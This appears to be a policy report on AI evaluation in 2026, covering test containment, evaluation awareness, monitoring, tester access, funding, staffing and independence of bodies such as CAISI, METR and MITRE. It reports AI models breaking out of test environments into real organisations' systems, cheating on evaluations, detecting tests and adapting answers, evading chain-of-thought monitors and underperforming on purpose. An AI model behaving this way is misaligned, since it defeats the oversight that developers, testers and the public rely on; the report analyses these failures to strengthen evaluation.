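In 2026, badly configured evaluations let AI models reach the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Kumari reports that in the attack on Hugging Face the same month, OpenAI's models had become focused on solving their evaluation and tried to get information about it.

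The second incident resembles the cheating that spoiled METR's measurement. An agent that searches its test environment for the answers produces an unreliable score. If it can get out of that environment, the same search can lead it to break into other systems.

A lab that tests capable agents therefore needs containment that works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Before a test begins, its staff should at least:

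- cut off the test network from the internet and copy in any outside material the agent needs
- use only targets that the lab owns, with names and addresses that don't belong to anyone else
- give the agent passwords that work nowhere outside the test
- keep the answers and the scoring program on a machine that the agent can't reach
- limit how many agents run at once and record what they send one another
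- have people try to escape from the environment themselves
- decide who can stop the test and whom to warn if something gets out.

This is a lot of work, and it makes evaluation awareness harder to avoid. A network with no internet, a made-up company and no other users looks like a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), inconsistencies in the data or tool responses can reveal a test. A lab can add realistic emails, old files and simulated colleagues, but each addition costs money and might itself look wrong.

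The benefits office's claims software is much easier to contain. Lab staff can run it on copied files with no connection to the payment system, so the worst result is a bad draft that nobody sends.

### How can testers respond?

#### Keep the tests private

Scale and NIST already keep developers from training on the questions in DualChem and the hidden datasets. METR also keeps some tasks private and bars the companies that run open models on its behalf from retaining the data.

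Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent saturation, though, and it can make mistakes in the test harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems are public. A lab with a secret test should have a second group of experts work through it, including the questions every model gets right.

#### Write longer and less tidy tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its measure of the length of tasks AI models can finish. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The original paper put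 the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

Adding longer tasks keeps the tests useful for only a little longer. If the longest useful task were ten times as long as the best model's horizon, and that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the task's length in a year. Longer tasks also cost more to time. At $150 an hour, one attempt by an expert would cost $2,400 for a 16-hour task and $60,000 for a 400-hour one. For the new long tasks, METR had to estimate how much time people would need.

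Models still have plenty of room to improve on the open-ended tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But only people can judge work like this, so the tests are slower and experts have more to disagree about.

Another option is a measure with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", which compares how much an AI and a human have to spend to make the same improvement. The horizon is the budget at which the two do equally well, with the AI better value below it and the human above.

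METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% increase in speed. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5% respectively, and the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

This seems a useful addition because it counts small improvements rather than relying on a pass mark. But the human cost came from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain. Even this contest could run out of room for improvement, since participants have already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

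#### Have AI write the tests

If AI could write good tests, test writers might keep pace with the models, but the evidence so far is discouraging. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

OpenAI's figures from its own research support the same conclusion. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 29% of the time at building environments for training and evaluating models.

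A success rate of 29% could still save time if people can spot the failures quickly. Spotting them quickly may be realistic for variations on an existing test, such as 200 more claim files with a missing page. It is less realistic for a new kind of test, where the hard part is deciding what to measure.

#### Monitor the model all the time

OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. Real use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring with finding important incidents.

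Monitoring may be falling behind too. AIAIAI.FYI reports that UK AISI has warned policymakers that monitoring is advancing too slowly compared with the models. One important method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded these monitors better than GPT-6 Astra did.

Models can also do more without writing down their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This test was also close to saturation, so the researchers could only bound the figure between 8 minutes and an hour. They had earlier predicted that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss what a model works out this way, so it should also check what the model does.

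#### Look inside the model

Reading a model's internal activity can reveal evaluation awareness that the model doesn't mention, as in Anthropic's audits. This is probably the most promising response to the problem because it doesn't depend on fooling the model. But Anthropic admits that its methods for measuring awareness are imperfect, and outsiders can't use them without access to the model's internals. METR argues that a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because testers would need deep access to the developer's systems. The benefits office's vendor doesn't have such access to the language model it rents, and neither would a lab the office hired.

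### Tests of narrow systems last longer

Most of these problems are much smaller for a system with one fixed job. If the claims software only reads housing claims and drafts decisions, a set of 500 closed claims should remain a useful test as long as the rules, the forms and the claimants stay roughly the same. A near-perfect score is also welcome, because the office only needs to know whether the software meets its requirements, while METR needs tasks that models fail in order to find their limits.

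The software has little opportunity to cheat or escape if it can only read files and write text. Its model might still distinguish artificial claims from real ones, but the office can compare the test results with a sample of real decisions every month.

General-purpose agents have no fixed job, so testers have to keep guessing what else the agents might do, and this may get harder. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that the company's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

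An ordinary software update can turn a narrow system into a general one. If the vendor lets the claims software search the web, email claimants and change records, the 500 closed claims still test how well it drafts decisions, but not what it might send to a claimant or do after reading a malicious web page. The office's assurance plan should require new tests for each new permission, even if the language model stays the same.

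## Do the labs have enough time, access, money and staff?

Every new test takes time to write and run, and testers of frontier models usually have to finish before a release date the developer has chosen. They also rely on the developer for access, and they need money for computing and salaries.

### How long do testers get?

Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have demanded results from outside evaluators on very short deadlines, but exact figures are rare. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. The same month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time with simple agent software, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

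A rushed test of dangerous abilities therefore tends to make a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is.

Models also replace one another quickly. Epoch AI (2026) counts 17 changes of lead on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, with the median leader staying on top for about seven weeks. One team could test the roughly seven new leaders a year if each test took a month. But testers can't know in advance which model will take the lead, two releases may fall in the same week, and developers release many updates that never lead the index.

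Some methods are too slow for this pace. The trial in which novices attempted virology tasks lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so a newer model would typically have overtaken the leading one before the results arrived. Such results are still useful because people keep using older models, but they come too late to affect the release.

Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model. This made-up schedule for a single cyber test shows how quickly they go:

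| Days | Work | What can go wrong if staff rush it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Get access and check that the testing tools work with the model | A faulty tool makes the model look weak |
| 4–10 | Adapt old tests and build new ones | The tests are too easy, or the model has seen them |
| 11–19 | Run 45 attempts, five a day | Rare successes don't show up |
| 20–25 | Read the records and look for cheating and faults | The score is wrong |
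| 26–30 | Have outside experts and the developer check the report | Officials act on a mistake |

The schedule has no spare days. If the developer replaces the model with an improved version on day 15, the staff would have to restart the runs on day 16 and finish on day 35, even if the tests still work.

To meet the deadline, they could cut the new runs to four days, or 20 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 5%, the chance of seeing at least one success falls from 90% to 64%. If they see none, they can rule out only success rates above about 14%, rather than above 6%.

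An assurance lab is usually under less pressure of this kind, because an agency that hasn't yet deployed its software can wait.

### What do testers get to see?

Developers can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). "Access" can mean several different things, and each helps with a different question:

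| Type of access | Question it can help to answer | What developers have granted |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the version for release | What can a user make the model do? | Common, and often available before release to testers with agreements |
| A version without safeguards | What could the model do if someone got past its safeguards? | CAISSI frequently receives versions with reduced or removed safeguards |
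| The model's written reasoning | Did the model suspect a test or plan to cheat? | METR studied the reasoning of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in |
| The weights, which are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour | What is going on inside the model, and could a thief retrain it to do harm? | Anyone can download those of open models, but developers of closed models do not appear to have handed theirs to outside testers |
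| The developer's own records | Did the model see the test in training, and has it misbehaved inside the company? | METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which redacted the most important evidence from the published account |

If a model gets only 10% of the questions right on a test of weapons knowledge, testers who can only query it can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge, is giving vague answers because of its safeguards, or is doing badly on purpose.

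If the score jumps to 60% on a version without safeguards, the safeguards explain the low score. If it stays at 10%, the model's written reasoning might show that it underperformed on purpose, though a model could do this without writing it down. Testers with access to the weights could also briefly retrain the model on some sample questions and answers. A large improvement on different questions would suggest that it already had the knowledge.

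For a high score, the developer's records could show whether the model had already seen the questions in training.

Developers have good reasons not to hand everything over. A stolen copy of the weights could be impossible to get back, and training records contain trade secrets. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a procedure for deciding what an evaluator should get:

1. Before testing, the evaluator writes a plan that lists the evidence it needs and for how long.
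2. An oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate to the question and the risk.
3. A company that objects to a request has to propose an alternative.
4. If the two sides can't agree, an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision.

They borrow parts of this from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from large online platforms. Sensitive material could stay in a controlled environment that restricts copying. This seems workable where a law requires the evaluation, but under a voluntary agreement, a developer that disliked the arbitrator's decision could withdraw.

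The benefits office could give an assurance lab its complaints, access to its clerks and any logs it had kept. But it can't tell the lab how the developer trained the language model inside its claims software, and its vendor may not know either. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to share some technical information with companies that build the models into their products. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to also require them to share it with the verifiers who examine the finished system.

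### How much money is there?

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reports. The amount has been the same for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

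With less money, testers can make fewer attempts, so their results are less certain. METR allowed AI models up to $10,000 per attempt when it compared their spending with that of humans. At that price, the 84 attempts needed to tell a version with a 30% success rate from one with a 60% success rate would cost $840,000, or about 8% of CAISSI's yearly appropriation. Ten attempts with each version would cost $200,000 but probably wouldn't show which was better.

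The British institute also has more public findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. Money may not fully explain the difference, because CAISSI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 on the same appropriation, and developers may not publish everything it reports to them.

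#### What might change in 2027

The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for the center, according to the House Science Committee hearing document *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The increase of about $16 million would also support 34 new posts for NIST's work on AI. That is about $470,000 per post, which would have to cover computing and other costs as well as pay.

The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54%. About two-thirds of the cut comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had added, so NIST's regular work would be cut much less. But funding for measurement and standards in biotechnology would fall by a third, to $38 million, and a center that assesses biological risks may well need help from the staff who do that work.

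In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because, he said, nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer reports another reason, which is that House rules kept the committee from exceeding $20 million.

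Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it, and a separate spending bill must then provide it. The House's 2027 spending bill would give NIST's research programs $725 million, excluding local projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $119 million less than in 2026. In November the government was still running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Stopgaps generally hold agencies at the previous year's funding level, so the center probably began the new financial year with no more money than before.

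MITRE does not appear to have published how much it spends on its lab. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the Federal AI Sandbox, the supercomputer the lab shares with MITRE's federal sponsors, cost about $20 million.

#### How much computing does a test need?

In 2024, xAI opened its Colossus training cluster in Memphis with 100,000 H100 chips, about 400 times as many as the Sandbox's 248, and developers have built larger clusters since.

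A testing lab doesn't need a cluster of that size. Training a model with N weights on D tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations. Running the finished model on T tokens during a test takes roughly 2 × N × T, so training needs about 3D/T times as much computing as the test.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens:

- A test of 600 questions, at 2,000 tokens each, uses 1.2 million tokens. Training needs about 50 million times as much computing.
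- METR's suite of 228 agent tasks, with six attempts at each, makes 1,368 attempts. If each uses 5 million tokens, the total is about 6.8 billion. Training needs only about 9,000 times as much.

On these assumptions, the agent test takes about 5,700 times as much computing as answering the questions. An agent that works for hours reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes, and each step uses more tokens. A lab that could once run its tests on a few chips may now need hundreds, or have to wait longer for results.

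For open models, the Sandbox still looks adequate. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80, so one copy would fit on 16 chips, and the whole Sandbox could run 15 copies at once, each serving several agents. (The lab would have to persuade MITRE's other sponsors to wait.)

Closed models usually run on the developer's machines, so a tester needs usage credit with the developer more than it needs its own chips. If the developer limits how many requests the tester can send per hour, a large budget won't speed up the test.

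### Who does the testing?

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was said to be part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department did not explain why, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman has been acting director since then while also running NIST.

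In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the center.

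These changes don't necessarily make test results less accurate. Two people familiar with the center's role told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing models as before. According to the same article, many people think its small staff includes some of the best technical experts in Washington. But a director has to negotiate access with developers and persuade other officials to act on findings, and someone who stays for three months can hardly do either. UK AISI has also had turnover at the top, and appointed an interim director in September 2025.

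Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. It also has almost six times the funding, so it can spend nearly twice as much per person, which leaves more for computing and outside experts.

Kratsios told Congress in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and a senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. MITRE's research centers are free of many federal pay rules.

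A shortage of staff can spoil a test even after the computer runs are finished. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can hide a huge mistake along the way. Someone has to look at all the steps. If each of METR's 1,368 attempts takes 20 minutes to read, one person would need 456 hours, or more than 11 working weeks, to read them all. Two readers with six days could get through about a fifth of them.

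Hiring more staff with the same background could still leave some risks unnoticed. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many of them share friends, colleagues and ideas about risk with people at frontier companies, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite. They may be good at finding cyber weaknesses but fail to notice that a blind claimant can't use the form. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to also include people who know the field where the system will be used and, where relevant, people with disabilities.

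### Would the proposed remedies work?

**Standing access before release** would save the most time. If testers could use early versions of a model throughout its development, they could set up their tools and build their tests before the 30 days began. In the example schedule, that would free ten days, enough for another 50 attempts. They would still have to test the final version, because a late round of training can change what a model does. Standing access also gives thieves another way to reach the model, so the testers would need security nearly as strong as the developer's. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies, which could provide such access.

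**Shared test infrastructure** would let several agencies use a test that one of them had paid for. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is a start (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A Senate bill would create a program of testbeds for several agencies, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Small agencies could save a lot, but a mistake in a shared test or a leak of its questions would affect everyone who used it.

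**Funding set out in law** would make it harder for an administration to close the center, and more secure jobs might attract better candidates. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million, the center could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better". Even with $100 million, it couldn't force a developer to submit a model or hand over its records, so the money would mostly let it run more and better tests on the models it already gets to see.

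Secondments, which Kratsios calls "tours of duty", would bring in people who know how developers currently train their models. They may accept lower pay for a year or two, but not for a career. The Senate bill sets research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government, and would extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts until 2035. But if 20 people each stay for two years, the center has to replace ten of them every year, and the newcomers need time to get security clearances and learn the tests. The center would still need some permanent staff to maintain the tests and remember why they were designed as they were.

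**AI systems that run evaluations** could ease the shortage of people to read the records. Models are still poor at designing tests, but they can start runs, restart failed ones and search the records for cheating. Suppose 5% of METR's 1,368 attempts involve cheating, and an AI reader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The AI would flag about 127 attempts, which people could read in 42 hours instead of the 456 needed for all 1,368, but it would miss about seven attempts that involve cheating.

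In practice, nobody knows those rates in advance, and an AI reader might overlook tricks that a similar model uses. The staff could choose a reader from a different developer, plant known examples of cheating among the records, and count how many it finds. They should also read a random sample of the attempts it didn't flag.

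## Who pays for and controls the lab, and can it be independent?

A lab with enough money, access and staff can still give a misleading answer if whoever provides them wants a particular result. Testers may depend on the developer whose system they test, on the agency that wants to use the system, or on the government of the day. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of facility depends on each of these three.

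| Facility | Developer | Agency or other buyer | Government of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab run by a public-interest contractor, such as MITRE's | Weak, as long as its clients are agencies | Strong: the client may also sponsor the center that does the work | Strong: federal agencies renew its contracts |
| Government testing institute | Moderate: developers don't pay it, but can withhold models | Weak, except when it tests for other agencies | Strong: politicians control its leadership, budget and mandate |
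| Sector lab, such as the one at UMass Chan | Often strong: companies may pay for the tests | Often strong: a hospital linked to the lab may want the product | Moderate if it needs public grants |
| Private verifier | Strong if the developer hires it | Strong if the buyer hires it | Moderate if a state can withdraw its licence |

Dependence can distort findings even when everyone is honest. Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that bias can unconsciously influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it.

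### When the developer chooses and pays

A developer that hires its own tester can look for a lenient one, and may be able to keep a bad report private. A made-up example shows how much this matters, even if nobody puts pressure on the testers. Suppose there are five verifiers, and each passes 90% of sound systems but also 20% of systems with a serious fault:

- If the developer has to use one verifier and publish the result, a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing. A pass is 4.5 times as likely for a sound system as for a faulty one, so it tells a buyer something useful.
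- If the developer can try all five and publish only a pass, a faulty system has a 67% chance of getting one. A sound system is almost certain to get one too, so a pass is only about 1.5 times as likely for a sound system.

(This assumes that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If they all miss the same faults, the developer gains less by shopping around.)

Banks used this arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, paying credit rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, the bank could go to another that would, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

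The payment system was probably not the only cause, since the agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. But the agencies' experience and official recognition from the government did not prevent the failure. AI buyers might be even easier to mislead, because a benefits office may never learn that its software wrongly refused someone, whereas investors eventually find out when a mortgage defaults.

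### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as having access comparable to an employee's. Unlike a tester who can only send questions to a finished model, they could watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff.

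Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will red-team the models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. On average, each would spend at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISSI's annual appropriation.

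Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but they would all be AI developers, and before hiring Accenture, each could see how it had treated the others.

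On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Under these conditions, a developer could still pay a fixed fee. That is better than paying for a good result, but the evaluator may still want its contract renewed, which would give it a reason to soften its findings.

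METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment for its evaluations. It does accept free access and tokens from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about money better than the one about personal ties.

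#### Who decides what to publish?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might carry their trade secrets to rivals.

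The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Both measures would protect secrets, but company staff might speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator with only one company to study would find it harder to withdraw.

Anthropic told the news agency that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

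Anthropic then set out three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None announced |
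| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

The levels give the most freedom to the evaluators Anthropic trusts most. This may be reasonable for security, but a new evaluator hoping to move up a level has a reason to please Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in or depend on the company they evaluate. By that standard, an evaluator that needs Anthropic's permission to publish is not yet fully independent.

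In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the assessment team and choose which of its employees the team speaks to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

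Goodfire will use its tools to monitor training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. That could make the models safer, but if Goodfire later reported on those models, it would be evaluating its own work. Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling such help to the companies they evaluate, much as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

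#### Is the access worth the dependence?

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far for deep access, although it began before the embedded program. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and a lot of other unpublished data, then publicly disagreed with the company on one important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. An outsider with only the published report would have had much less basis for saying so.

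Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take METR's estimate of how fast the company's AI is improving largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

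The argument about speed is plausible, but a developer could use it to withhold almost anything of interest. A third party could help judge which redactions are justified and which merely suit the developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to an oversight body and giving the public a standard statement of the result and its limits. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep evidence from competitors, but a weak reason to keep it from an official bound to secrecy.

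Capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the company it watches, can also begin without a formal veto. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating its part in the Hugging Face break-in. They stayed for six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

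Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, interviews at the company will be less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

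Embedded evaluation still seems worth having, because without it outsiders would, for now, mostly see less. Its reports deserve more weight when the evaluator chose its own team and interviewees and could publish disagreements. A favourable report deserves very little weight if the developer had to approve it.

### When the agency is both sponsor and client

A lab like MITRE's has a different problem. The conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs, government-funded research centers like those MITRE runs, keep vendors' money out fairly well. If the benefits office asks such a center to test claims software, the center should gain nothing from the vendor's success or failure.

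The rules do less to prevent pressure from the agency itself. Suppose the head of the benefits office has promised to launch the software in January, and the department above the office sponsors the center. If the center finds too many mix-ups, the office could ask it to report only on typed claims, where the software does better, or keep calling the report a draft until after the launch. Neither would require ordering the center to change the figure. The center's managers also know that the sponsor will review their contract before renewing it. And since April 2025, White House policy has been for agencies to adopt AI faster.

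An agency has more reason than a developer to want the truth, because it will have to deal with the wrong decisions and the appeals. Some officials may prefer an overcautious lab, since an unfavorable report gives them an excuse not to change anything. An agency's pressure on the lab is therefore less predictable than a developer's, and probably weaker on average.

There appears to be no public case of MITRE softening a finding to please a sponsor. But most of its labs' reports are confidential, so outsiders probably wouldn't hear of one.

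An FFRDC may also have helped plan the system that the agency now wants it to test. This is more likely because the two work closely together and agencies go to FFRDCs for engineering advice. In that case, a different center should do the test. When MITRE opened its lab, it suggested that private companies might become paying clients. If they did, MITRE would also face the same kind of pressure as the developer.

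An agency can reduce these conflicts without a new law. It could:

- set the acceptable failure rate, and the kinds of claims to include, before the lab starts
- have an office with no stake in the launch pay for the test and receive the report
- send a copy to the agency's inspector general, who also reports to Congress
- publish a short summary, including anything the lab could not test.

### When the government controls the tester

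In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress had begun to ask why its public reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped.

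Critics fear that the White House could change or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. The report doesn't identify any finding that officials changed, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. But outsiders can hardly tell whether someone has altered an unpublished result.

Political pressure could also make findings too harsh. An administration that dislikes a developer might welcome bad results about that developer's models. This is plausible, since the White House removed the center's director in April, reportedly in part because he had worked for Anthropic.

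The center did release its draft guidance on uplift studies later in November. That guidance explains how to measure a danger, but an agency choosing between two models needs performance results for particular systems, like those in the missing reports.

The center may have good reasons not to publish some of its findings. A detailed report on a model's weapons knowledge could help a criminal, and the center's agreements with developers don't require it to publish. But it used to publish such reports, and neither reason explains why it stopped.

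Some people think that being close to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. According to Reuters, a White House official gave a more practical reason, coordination problems with the Commerce Department, the center's parent. The center can't stop a release, so its warnings have an effect only if someone powerful acts on them. If it found that a model could hack into banks, telling the White House directly that day might do more good than a careful report a month later.

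This is a good reason to let the center's staff brief the White House, but it does little to justify letting the White House decide what they publish. The government's road safety agency is also part of the executive branch, yet it publishes its crash test results. If the center had to publish a basic result for every released model by a fixed date, a missing report would at least be obvious.

The administration has so far preferred secrecy. Officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that other companies would not know enough about the reviews to take part. Two critics who want very different policies both object to decisions made in secret. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which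 generally favours light regulation, called the plan a "de facto licensing regime". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who wants stronger checks on developers, told the Associated Press that the government should explain such decisions in public.

### Which design would be more independent?

#### FFRDCs as assessors

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to check the National Security Agency's work on frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Her candidates include MITRE's center and those run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. She compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services for federal use, in which assessors examine a service but the government decides whether to approve it.

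These centers don't depend on developers' money, so they are better placed to be independent than a company that hopes for contracts from developers. But the proposal does little to reduce their dependence on the government. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose and pay the people who check one of its own agencies. A center that finds a serious mistake in the benchmarks would have to report it to its own sponsor. The design would be stronger if another department sponsored the center, or if the center also sent its report to the congressional intelligence committees.

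#### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for verification without choosing the verifier. Their system would work roughly like this:

1. A law makes companies pay a fee in advance, with the amount depending on things like the complexity of the assessment.
2. An oversight body decides which verifiers are qualified, and for which kinds of work.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified verifiers to bid, each with a plan for the tests. It looks at their competence and security before it compares prices.
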